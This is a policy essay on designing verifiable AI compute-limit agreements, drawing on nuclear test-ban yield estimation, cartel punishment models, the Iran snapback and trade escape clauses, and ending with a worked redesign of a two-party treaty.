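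Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield by comparing the size of its seismic wave with those from explosions of known yield. The American formula was based on American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains why the formula overestimated Soviet yields. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the cold, old rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than a Nevada one of the same yield. The problem had already appeared in 1965, when the formula put the yield of LONGSHOT, an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, at 300 kilotons.

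In 1976 the US Air Force centre that ran the seismic network began to report Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration later protested in private. The centre's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the formula needed a correction for geology, but it adopted one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. Since the formula is logarithmic, half a correction can leave a large error. Half the correction LONGSHOT needed would still have left the estimate for that 80-kiloton test at about 155 kilotons.

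From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) called such claims incorrect and attributed the error to neglect of geology. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, with the exact number depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. All the Soviet estimates were within the range expected if every test had complied.

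*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that remote seismic estimates were too inaccurate for effective verification. A Defense Department official told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have an actual yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading, because fewer than one in 40 tests of 300 kilotons would be estimated at 150 or less.

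Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay it. The two writers favored further limits on testing, so their account of their opponents' motives calls for some caution. But they are right that a cheat cannot exploit random error, because a 200-kiloton test is as likely to be measured above 250 kilotons as below 160. A constant bias is more dangerous, because a government that knew its tests were being underestimated could plan them to exploit it.

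The standard of proof also became stricter. In 1974 American officials accepted an uncertainty factor of two at 90 per cent confidence, which equals about 2.5 at 95 per cent. By the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy they claimed for their preferred on-site method.

### Slight breaches and measurements at the test sites

Some tests would have breached the limit even with perfect seismic measurement, because designers cannot predict a weapon's yield exactly. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not be violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. In the *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Brent Scowcroft directed the American ambassador not to commit the United States to any permissible size for such a breach. He also confirmed that the United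 States would test at design yields up to 150 kilotons. A device designed for exactly 150 kilotons might exceed that yield about half the time, so the United States needed this tolerance as much as the Soviet Union did.

Leaving the size of a slight breach undefined kept the 150-kiloton limit from becoming, say, 170, but it also left the parties with no agreed way to tell a slight breach from a serious one. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that it would take a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation had probably occurred. The table shows that if measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, even an alarm set at 185 kilotons would be false for 28 per cent of tests at the limit.

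The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives an estimate of the yield. An error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the explosive can change an estimate near the limit by about 50 kilotons.

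In 1988 the two countries held joint experiments at their test sites. Soviet scientists watched the Americans use CORRTEX on an American test in Nevada, and the method reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons. American officials said that the test was within the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. If these accounts are right, the method chosen to detect Soviet violations wrongly put a lawful American test over the limit.

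The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, says the joint experiments led to ratification on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the new procedures were never used to check a Soviet explosion.

The treaty had no automatic response to a high reading. If one had freed the other side from the limit, false alarms could have ended the treaty within a few years. Instead, they contributed to mistrust and a long delay in ratification, while both sides kept to the limit.

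### Why innocent parties sometimes have to fight

Ignoring doubtful alarms also has a drawback. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) analysed this problem for a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not its rivals' output. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand is weak.

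The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competitive behaviour for a fixed time and then resume cooperation. If this punishment is severe enough, no firm cheats, so every price war results from weak demand. The firms know this, but they must still carry out the punishment, because a firm could overproduce without risk if the others always ignored a low price.

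To put numbers on this, suppose that each party to an agreement gains 10 a year while all cooperate and 4 a year during a punishment. A party that cheats while the others cooperate gains 15. An alarm occurs in 10 per cent of years if nobody cheats and in 50 per cent if one party does. Honest parties therefore have ten good years, on average, before each punishment, while a cheat has two. Ignoring interest, the average annual gains are:

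| Length of punishment | Honest party | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 years | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 years | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| 10 years | 7.0 | 5.8 |

A party gains by cheating unless the punishment lasts at least three years. At that length, honest parties spend three years in every 13 punishing one another even though no one has cheated. A ten-year punishment deters cheating more strongly, but honest parties then spend half of their time punishing one another.

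A cartel can reduce this waste by accepting somewhat lower profits in normal times, which lets it deter cheating with fewer or shorter price wars. An AI agreement might likewise work better with a looser limit, because its parties would have less to gain by breaking it.

### Whether states and AI companies resemble a cartel

Green and Porter assume a stable industry whose firms expect to keep dealing with one another. AI changes quickly, and some developers may believe that a year's lead would be decisive. A punishment that starts after a developer has gained such a lead will not deter it.

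Their firms also cannot punish one member alone. Seismologists, by contrast, knew whose test they were measuring, and the agreement between A and B freezes only the party that crossed the threshold. Collective punishment would make sense only for a signal that doesn't identify the party responsible, such as chips disappearing from the world market without a known buyer.

Another assumption is that everyone sees the same price, but governments often keep their evidence secret. If B retaliates because of intelligence that A has not seen, A cannot tell the retaliation from a breach and may retaliate in turn.

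The greatest difference is that a price war in the cartel model leaves no lasting change, because the firms then cut output again and the price recovers. If AI companies responded to an alarm by suspending their training limits for a year, they would end the year with larger models and would probably keep them. A temporary loss of access to chips would be a better punishment, but the supplier would lose sales and might want to end it early, whereas no firm in the cartel gains by ending a price war alone.

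Punishments may also last longer than the parties planned. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports an experiment testing this theory, in which permanent price wars fitted participants' behaviour better than temporary ones. If governments behaved the same way, one false alarm could end an agreement. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent a year, such an agreement would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. The experiment also found that monitoring helped firms collude, while information about demand did not help and sometimes reduced cooperation. A laboratory market is weak evidence about states, but the result suggests that observing what developers do is better than trying to explain ambiguous signals afterwards.

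### Automatic responses and votes

A vote can filter out false alarms if the voters can recognise them. Suppose a council in the earlier example approves a punishment after one in five false alarms and after half of the alarms that occur when someone is cheating. The punishment must now last four years to deter cheating, but honest parties suffer it so rarely that they average 9.6 a year instead of 8.6.

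The advantage disappears if the members vote by alliance. When they approve half of all alarms regardless of the evidence, the punishment must last six years, and the figure for honest parties returns to 8.6. If the accused party or a loyal ally can veto every punishment, no punishment is long enough.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed to overcome the veto. It limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power reactors. Inspectors could measure this stockpile far more accurately than seismologists could measure a distant explosion. In July 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that Iran had exceeded the limit by only about 1 per cent. Nobody disputed the reading, because Iran had announced the step in advance as a response to the American withdrawal from the agreement a year earlier.

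But crossing 300 kilograms did not automatically trigger a response. Under UN Security Council Resolution 2231, a participant in the agreement first had to make the political decision to notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The earlier UN sanctions would then return automatically, a process known as snapback, unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not stop this with a veto, because a veto can only prevent a resolution from passing.

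Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, six years after the crossing. By then Iran's stockpile was more than 40 times the permitted size. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of 15 votes, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

Iran, Russia and China called the snapback unlawful. They argued that the three European governments had not completed the agreement's dispute procedure and had broken their own commitments by keeping sanctions they should have lifted. The Europeans answered that they had begun the procedure in January 2020, had stayed in the agreement, and were responding to plain breaches. Their case was stronger than that of the United States, which tried to start the snapback in 2020 after leaving the agreement. Most Council members denied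 that it still had the right to do so. Yet Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions restored in 2025, and sanctions depend on states to enforce them. The automatic procedure prevented a veto, but it could not settle who was entitled to start it or make other governments comply.

### Who gains from an alarm or a delay

The right to start the snapback would expire on 18 October 2025, so Iran gained from delay, and the Europeans had to start it before then or lose the threat. Until the deadline neared, the threat had probably been more useful to them unused. They offered to postpone the snapback for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

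A company that trails in an AI race would gain from an alarm that freezes the leader, even if it suspected the alarm was false. The leader would gain from a slow investigation, because it could continue training in the meantime. A government might welcome a false alarm as an excuse to leave an agreement, or overlook a real breach to preserve one. All of them could act on these incentives without falsifying a measurement, by arguing for a cautious estimate instead of a central one or by asking for another test.

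The choice of who judges the evidence matters as much as the choice between a vote and an automatic rule. Van der Vink and Paine point out that in the test-ban dispute, the American institutions that decided whether the treaties could be verified also opposed further limits on testing.

### Errors in measuring AI

Suppose an outside analyst using the hardware method knows the number and type of chips but has only typical ranges for the share of peak speed achieved (20 to 60 per cent) and the length of a leading run (two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues). The midpoints of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, could be wrong by a factor of 1.7 for the share and 1.4 for the length. If the two errors are independent and each range covers 95 per cent of cases, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 1.9, close to the seismologists'. The analyst would then place a run of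 8 × 10^24 FLOP above the EU threshold of 10^25 about 25 per cent of the time, and a run of 1.33 × 10^25 below it about 19 per cent of the time.

Access to the developer's records would remove much of this error. Some of the remaining error could persist from run to run, as the geological bias did. If a developer always used its chips more efficiently than the analyst assumed, the analyst would underestimate every run, and the developer might learn to exploit this. Inspectors could correct the bias by measuring one run of known size, much as an explosion of known yield calibrates a test site. The rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same, but inspectors would have to recalibrate whenever the developer changed its chips or methods.

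Erben and colleagues make a similar choice to the Air Force panel. When several models share a chip and use different number formats, current tools cannot separate their use of it. They recommend assuming the smallest format, for which the chip's peak speed is highest. This avoids undercounting, but halving the length of the numbers typically doubles the speed, so the estimate could be up to twice the true figure. A run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 1.2 × 10^25.

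Inspectors may also have no measurement for a facility because they have not found it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the facilities that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. That left hundreds of thousands to millions of chips with no known owner. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so intelligence agencies could probably find more. But as the compute limit falls, smaller facilities can breach it, and inspectors are more likely to miss them because they employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

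The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient would switch off any monitored chips whose use inspectors could not verify. This rule risks false alarms to avoid missing breaches. The owner would lose computing time but could restart the chips once the doubt was resolved.

Capability scores vary even when nobody manipulates them. Suppose a threshold is 50 correct answers on a test of 100 independent questions. A model that would answer 48 per cent of all such questions correctly reaches the threshold about 38 per cent of the time. A model that would answer 55 per cent correctly falls short about 13 per cent of the time. With 1,000 questions and a threshold of 500, these error rates fall to about 11 per cent and less than 0.1 per cent.

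Adding questions will not fix a test that consistently measures the wrong thing. A model may score too high because its training data contained the answers, or too low because the testers did not give it suitable tools or instructions. Scores that are too low are harder to detect because a failed attempt does not prove that a better one would fail, as the public jailbreak challenge showed.

Capability also can't be measured until a model is at least partly trained. Seismic readings likewise came only after a nuclear test, but the Nixon and Ford administrations accepted this because a single undetected test above 150 kilotons would bring little military advantage, and a long series would be noticed. In AI, a single training run could produce the model an agreement was meant to prevent, and the developer could copy it before the test results arrived. An AI agreement could therefore safely allow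 one or two slight breaches a year, as the test ban could, only if its threshold were well below the level at which models become dangerous.

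## Design choices that reduce evasion and ratchet effects

Most of the failures in earlier agreements have known remedies, but a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, setting a party's baseline at its highest-ever level avoids penalizing it for later restraint, but also gives it a reason to do an oversized training run to raise that baseline. The evidence for these remedies comes mostly from tax, trade and arms control, because nobody has yet operated a compute agreement.

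| Failure | Design choice | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunching | Graduated duties, with reporting well below the restriction | Bunching disappeared at Pakistan's old tax notches after the 2008 reform | More developers to supervise |
| Division | Counting across affiliates and over time | California's SB 53 does both, but nobody has measured the effect | Disputes over what belongs together |
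| Slow growth | Rate, level and cumulative limits together | The farm-import trigger tightens as imports gain market share | Several quantities to verify |
| Baseline inflation | A reference period that ended before talks began | Caps based on 2000–2004 limited waste at HCFC-22 plants but did not stop it | Old inequalities persist |
| Penalties for restraint | Unused allowance that a party may keep, within bounds | Under the Washington treaty, a navy that delayed building carriers kept its full tonnage | Saved allowance permits a jump |
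| False alarms | A first crossing that brings inspection only | Crossing an EU-Mercosur threshold starts an investigation, not a duty | Delay |

### Bunching and division

Graduated duties replace one large jump in cost with several small ones. In the earlier example, a rule that cost 15 at size 100 made about 15 actors stop there. If a drafter spreads that cost over five steps of 3, at sizes 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180, the only actors who stop at a step are those who would otherwise have been up to 3 units above it. About 15 actors still hold back, but each gives up an average of 1.5 units instead of 7.5, so the lost activity falls by four-fifths. This reduction is an improvement if the rule is meant to bring developers under scrutiny, but a drawback if it is meant to hold them back.

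felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a progressive tax on a company's research compute, followed by a hard cap. The tax suits harms that grow smoothly with capability, and the cap suits those that arrive suddenly. The tax would restrain companies less over time, because they would be willing to pay more for compute as it became more productive.

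Reporting can start much lower than either, since it places little burden on developers. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues sets the reporting threshold at a hundredth of the size at which training becomes illegal. Reports on these smaller training runs would also give regulators the data they now lack to measure bunching.

To stop parties from dividing an activity to stay below a threshold, a rule must specify whose activity counts together and over what period. felipecalerof concedes that limits on each company invite companies to split, so a regulator would have to count related companies together. Drafters can't foresee every way to divide an activity, so they may add a general anti-circumvention clause. The clause could apply based on why a party separated the work, which requires evidence of intent. It could instead apply whenever the parts can be combined into a model above the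 threshold. Inspectors can check that more easily, but the test would also cover a laboratory that trains several models from a common base for ordinary reasons. In the Zapad disputes, Russia itself judged whether its exercises belonged together. An anti-circumvention clause would need someone other than the party under scrutiny to make that judgement.

### Limits on rate, level and total

A rate limit and a fixed level together restrain sudden jumps and slow climbs. A party could still train many moderate models and combine them without inspectors noticing, so a third limit can cover the total compute a party uses in a year.

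Another reason to cap all research compute is that only such a cap would slow the experiments that produce better algorithms. These experiments are separate from final training runs, which felipecalerof reports take only about a tenth of a company's research compute, though this figure comes mainly from one estimate for one laboratory in one year.

The wider cap is harder to enforce. Research compute is spread over many small jobs, and a company could label some of it as service to customers. An auditor can subtract the compute that customers use from the company's total capacity and compare the remainder with the declared research figure, but this check is only as accurate as the customer figure. A cap on single runs is a useful backstop because a large run is harder to disguise. Caps on companies also bind only the leaders, so the companies behind them may catch up, which is a drawback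 for anyone who fears a close race.

### Fixed baselines and saved allowance

A baseline from before the negotiations removes the reward for padding, but it can leave a newcomer with almost no allowance. A minimum allowance for every party would help. If each party could train up to twice its reference figure or 50 units, whichever is greater, the newcomer in the earlier example would get 50 units instead of 20. The drawback is a larger combined total, which grows with every state that joins.

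If a limit rises on a schedule, a party that pauses can catch up later, but it can also make the sudden jump described earlier. A drafter can cap that jump by requiring that each new model be no more than four times as large as the party's largest earlier one, which lets the party recover one missed doubling at a time.

### Starting and ending a restriction

A restriction with a single threshold can switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose a rule restricts a company whenever capabilities research takes more than 15 per cent of its compute, and an auditor measures the share every month. If the true share stays at 15 per cent, random error puts about half the readings above the threshold, and the restriction starts or stops about six times a year.

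Setting separate thresholds for starting and ending a restriction makes it less likely that measurement error will switch it on and off. The restriction might start above 15 per cent and end only below 12. If 12 is two standard deviations below the true share, a monthly reading will be low enough to end the restriction by mistake only once in 44 months on average. But a company that makes a small, real improvement also stays restricted, and two companies at 13 per cent can face different rules because one of them was once at 16. The method works only for metrics that can fall. A finished model doesn't lose its capabilities, so a capability trigger needs another condition for release, such as better safeguards.

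A margin below the legal line protects against accidental crossings. A developer can stop a run at exactly 200 units, so it needs little margin for compute, but it can't stop training at an exact level of capability. If it tests the model each time training compute grows by half, the model may cross the threshold just after one test and keep improving until the next, so the developer has to act at least one interval early. More frequent tests allow a smaller margin but cost more.

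In a two-stage alarm, crossing the first threshold triggers only an inspection, and the restriction begins if inspectors confirm the breach. An inspection does an innocent party little harm, so the drafter can set the first threshold low and miss fewer breaches. However, the party may finish and copy a model before the inspectors arrive. Briefly halting the training run until the inspection ends would limit that risk, but it would also delay innocent parties.

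Expiry and review dates keep an old restriction from continuing by default. Brundage and colleagues go further for audits. They propose that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, and that major releases and serious incidents prompt new reviews. A trigger could work the same way, so that a threshold based on a particular training method would lapse once developers changed the method.

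However, expiry can cause a rush because the unused compute that worries the AI Futures Project becomes available all at once. felipecalerof argues that a short pause that ends before models become dangerous may therefore gain no time when time is most useful. Raising the limit in steps after the expiry date would reduce the rush but delay the agreed end of the restrictions.

### An escape clause with a price

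Governments can't always foresee how much domestic pressure they will face to break a promise. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that governments should therefore want an escape clause, but one that is costly to use. In their model, a government learns each period how much it would gain by breaking the agreement. It can then comply, pay a cost to suspend its obligations for that period, or break the agreement for good.

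The most the government would give up to stay in the agreement is K, which depends on the value of future cooperation. If B and k are both above K, it leaves. Otherwise, it complies when B is less than k and uses the clause when B is at least k.

Suppose K is 8, and the gain from breaking the agreement is 2 in 70 per cent of years, 6 in 20 per cent and 12 in the remaining 10 per cent. For simplicity, K stays the same however often the government uses the clause.

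| Cost of escape (k) | Gain of 2 | Gain of 6 | Gain of 12 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | It never keeps its promise |
| 4 | Complies | Escapes | Escapes | It complies in 70% of years and never leaves |
| 7 | Complies | Complies | Escapes | It complies in 90% of years and never leaves |
| 10 | Complies | Complies | Leaves | It has a 35% chance of staying for ten years |

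A cost of 7 does best here but leaves little room for error. If future cooperation were worth only 6, the government would leave in the first year and gain 12. Negotiators who are unsure how much future cooperation is worth might prefer a cost of 4 and accept more frequent escapes.

A government that suspends its obligations under an escape clause pays the cost openly, without a court having to collect it, because it would otherwise lose the other members' cooperation. The other members tolerate the suspension because they may need one themselves. An international body only has to report whether the government has paid. Rosendorff and Milner also expect escape clauses to make agreements easier to reach, because parties bargain less fiercely over terms they can later suspend.

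Trade records fit the argument that governments use an escape clause less when doing so carries a heavier burden. Between 1950 and 1994, governments invoked the GATT's main escape clause, which entitled exporters to compensation or retaliation, 150 times. They used antidumping duties, which gave exporters no such right, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. The comparison is imperfect because an antidumping case involves allegations of unfairly low prices, while the escape clause requires proof of serious injury. Rosendorff and Milner cite Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept currencies within agreed bands, as an example of too heavy a burden. It became stricter about when members could change their rates, and Britain and Italy left in 1992.

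They note that arms-control treaties often let members withdraw but seldom let them suspend their obligations, perhaps because domestic pressure matters less in arms control than in trade. The naval escalator clauses were an exception. An AI agreement may be closer to trade, since companies, investors and customers would press a government for relief.

A government may also exaggerate the political pressure it faces. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, show that if only the government knows how strong the pressure is, and it gives up nothing by using an escape clause, it will always claim enough pressure to use it. The clause is then worthless. They examine three requirements that could discourage false claims: applying the full emergency tariff even when the government wants a lower one, paying its trading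 partner, or waiting before using the clause again.

A waiting period between uses of an escape clause would be a weak deterrent in AI if a party expected the race to end before it needed the clause again. The party would also keep any model it trained under the clause, whereas an emergency tariff ends. An AI agreement would therefore have to offset a lasting gain, for instance by slowing the party's permitted growth for several years.

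### Precision, discretion and secrecy

A fixed threshold becomes outdated, but if officials can change it freely, developers will try to influence them. One compromise is for the agreement to fix the procedure for changes by setting review dates, limiting how far the threshold may move at each review, and excluding the parties' own recent training from the evidence. felipecalerof suggests publishing a path of future limits that takes effect unless a central body overrides it. Delaying a decision would then benefit a party that is happy with the path, but not one that wants looser limits. The path also depends on forecasts of AI progress, which have been unreliable.

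Precise rules and broad principles are each weak where the other is strong. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that requires a particular test. A rule gives developers more certainty and is easier to enforce, but it goes out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking. A principle adapts better but takes more work to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles under close supervision, building up the regulator's expertise, and then adding more rules.

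This advice assumes that a regulator can judge a company's safety practices better than it can write detailed instructions. That is plausible within one country, but two rival governments have no regulator that both trust, so a broad standard would give them more to argue about. They could use a precise number to decide when inspection starts and a broader standard to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

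The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 tried to combine the two approaches. Pistillo and Villalobos report that it also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This definition would have kept pace with better algorithms without new legislation, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance to know whether the law applied. The final version used fixed numbers for compute and cost.

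Keeping test questions secret involves a similar trade-off. Developers can train a model to pass or fail a test if its questions are published, but an accused party can't check whether the test was fair if they are secret. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, publish summaries, and give full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Testers could also publish the subjects and scoring method in advance and release the questions after use. They would then need to write new questions for every test and show that the new set was as hard as the old one.

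Adding metrics closes some gaps, but the agreement must specify how to combine them. Suppose each of three independent metrics gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of innocent cases and misses 20 per cent of breaches.

| Metrics that must cross their thresholds | False alarms | Missed breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27% | 1% |
| At least two | 3% | 10% |
| All three | 0.1% | 49% |

Requiring two out of three works well in this example, but real metrics are rarely independent. For example, a developer that moves its effort from training to inference lowers both its training compute and its largest recorded run. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Several limits on training would all miss that shift. Each added metric also gives parties another definition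 to contest. A draft AI law by Chinese scholars, which Pistillo and Villalobos cite, refers to models that reach "a certain level" in aspects such as compute, parameters or scale of use, and lawyers could argue about all three.

### Antitrust limits on agreements between companies

Antitrust law limits American companies' ability to write such an agreement among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint promise to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If the court found that the agreement had no purpose except restriction, it would be illegal per se, and a safety justification would probably not change that. If the restriction were part of a legitimate joint project, the court would apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the restriction's benefits against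 its harm to competition. A federal statute on joint research gives only partial protection.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Officials are sceptical too. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". The Justice Department has offered to meet companies with specific concerns, and its business-review procedure lets them ask about a planned arrangement before starting it.

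Companies already face this risk. A lawsuit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The filing doesn't show that such an agreement exists, but it may make companies more careful about what they say to one another.

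Antitrust law poses less risk for a company that adopts its own trigger or admits outside evaluators, because it can do either without coordinating with competitors. A trigger that depends on competitors' behaviour is riskier because it can look more like an exchange of promises. A 2014 government policy statement lets companies share information about cyber threats, but Mondaq notes that it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies would be safer reporting their compute plans to an agency or independent auditor than to one another. A threshold that limits all of them would be safest in legislation, although they might then lobby for one that suits them.

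### The agreement between A and B, redesigned

The redesigned agreement below keeps the original growth allowance, a doubling each year, so any improvement comes from the other terms. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Old version | New version, in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Size of a single run | All compute in a finished model, including earlier stages and the models it combines, across affiliates |
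| Baseline | Largest run of the previous 12 months | 100 units, from a year that ended before talks began |
| Line | Twice the baseline | 200 units, doubling each year up to a fixed level of 1,000 |
| Saved allowance | None | Usable up to four times the party's largest model finished at least 12 months earlier |
| Total training in 12 months | No limit | Training stops above 400 units and may resume below 300 |
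| Early duties | None | Notice from 50 units, inspection from 150 |
| Response to a crossing | 12-month freeze on larger runs | The party locks the model away until the line reaches its size, and for six months after that |
| Review | None | After two years, with the limits unchanged unless both parties agree |

The thresholds for total training, notice and inspection rise in proportion to the line. A model above 1,000 units needs both parties' approval, and a model trained without that approval stays locked until both approve.

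An escape clause also lets a party train one model up to twice its line, though never above 1,000 units, if it accepts a line one year behind schedule for the next three years. It may not use the clause again during that time. If A uses it in year 1, A can train 400 units while B can train only 200. B can match A's model in year 2, and A's line is lower than B's in years 3 and 4 (400 against 800, then 800 against 1,000). Whether that penalty is moderate depends on how much A values the first year. If A thinks an early lead would be decisive, the penalty is too small.

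To compare how the versions handle measurement error, suppose that outside estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.9 and inspectors' estimates to within a factor of 1.2, each in 95 per cent of cases. The old version relies only on outside estimates.

| Test | Old version | New version | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doubles its largest model every year | No freeze, and 3,200 units in year 5 | Growth stops at 1,000 units in year 4 | Better algorithms still make each 1,000-unit model more capable |
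| A trains a 1,000-unit model in five stages of 200 in year 1 | No freeze | The second stage crosses the line | Inspectors can't count a facility they haven't found |
| A trains a needless 200-unit model in year 1 | Its limit for year 2 rises from 200 to 400 | Its line for year 2 is 400 either way | Padding can still pay after two quiet years |
| A trains a lawful 170-unit model | A wrongful freeze 31% of the time | An inspection every time, but a wrongful lock only 4% of the time | Inspectors see confidential information and sometimes make mistakes |

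If A disguised the five stages as separate models, the third would still take A's total above the 400-unit limit. But that limit would also stop an honest party from training five unrelated models of 100 units each.

The remaining incentive to pad comes from the bound on saved allowance. If A trains nothing larger than 100 units through year 2, it may train a model of at most 400 units in year 3, although the schedule allows 800. Training a needless 200-unit model in year 2 would raise that limit to 800. Removing the bound would end this incentive but would allow an eightfold jump, from 100 to 800 units.

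The two-stage alarm also catches more breaches. If A trains 260 units and declares 140, an outside estimate misses the breach about 21 per cent of the time under the old version. Under the new one, an estimate above 150 triggers an inspection, so A escapes detection only about 5 per cent of the time. This assumes that the inspectors get access and that their errors are independent of the outside analyst's.

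The new version also removes most of the reward for an all-or-nothing jump. If A trains a 1,000-unit model at the start of year 1, it must lock the model away until the middle of year 4, six months after it could lawfully have trained one that size. But A still has the weights, and the more capable the locked model is, the more A would gain by leaving the agreement and using it. B could ask for deletion instead of a lock, but A would then have more reason to hide the model.
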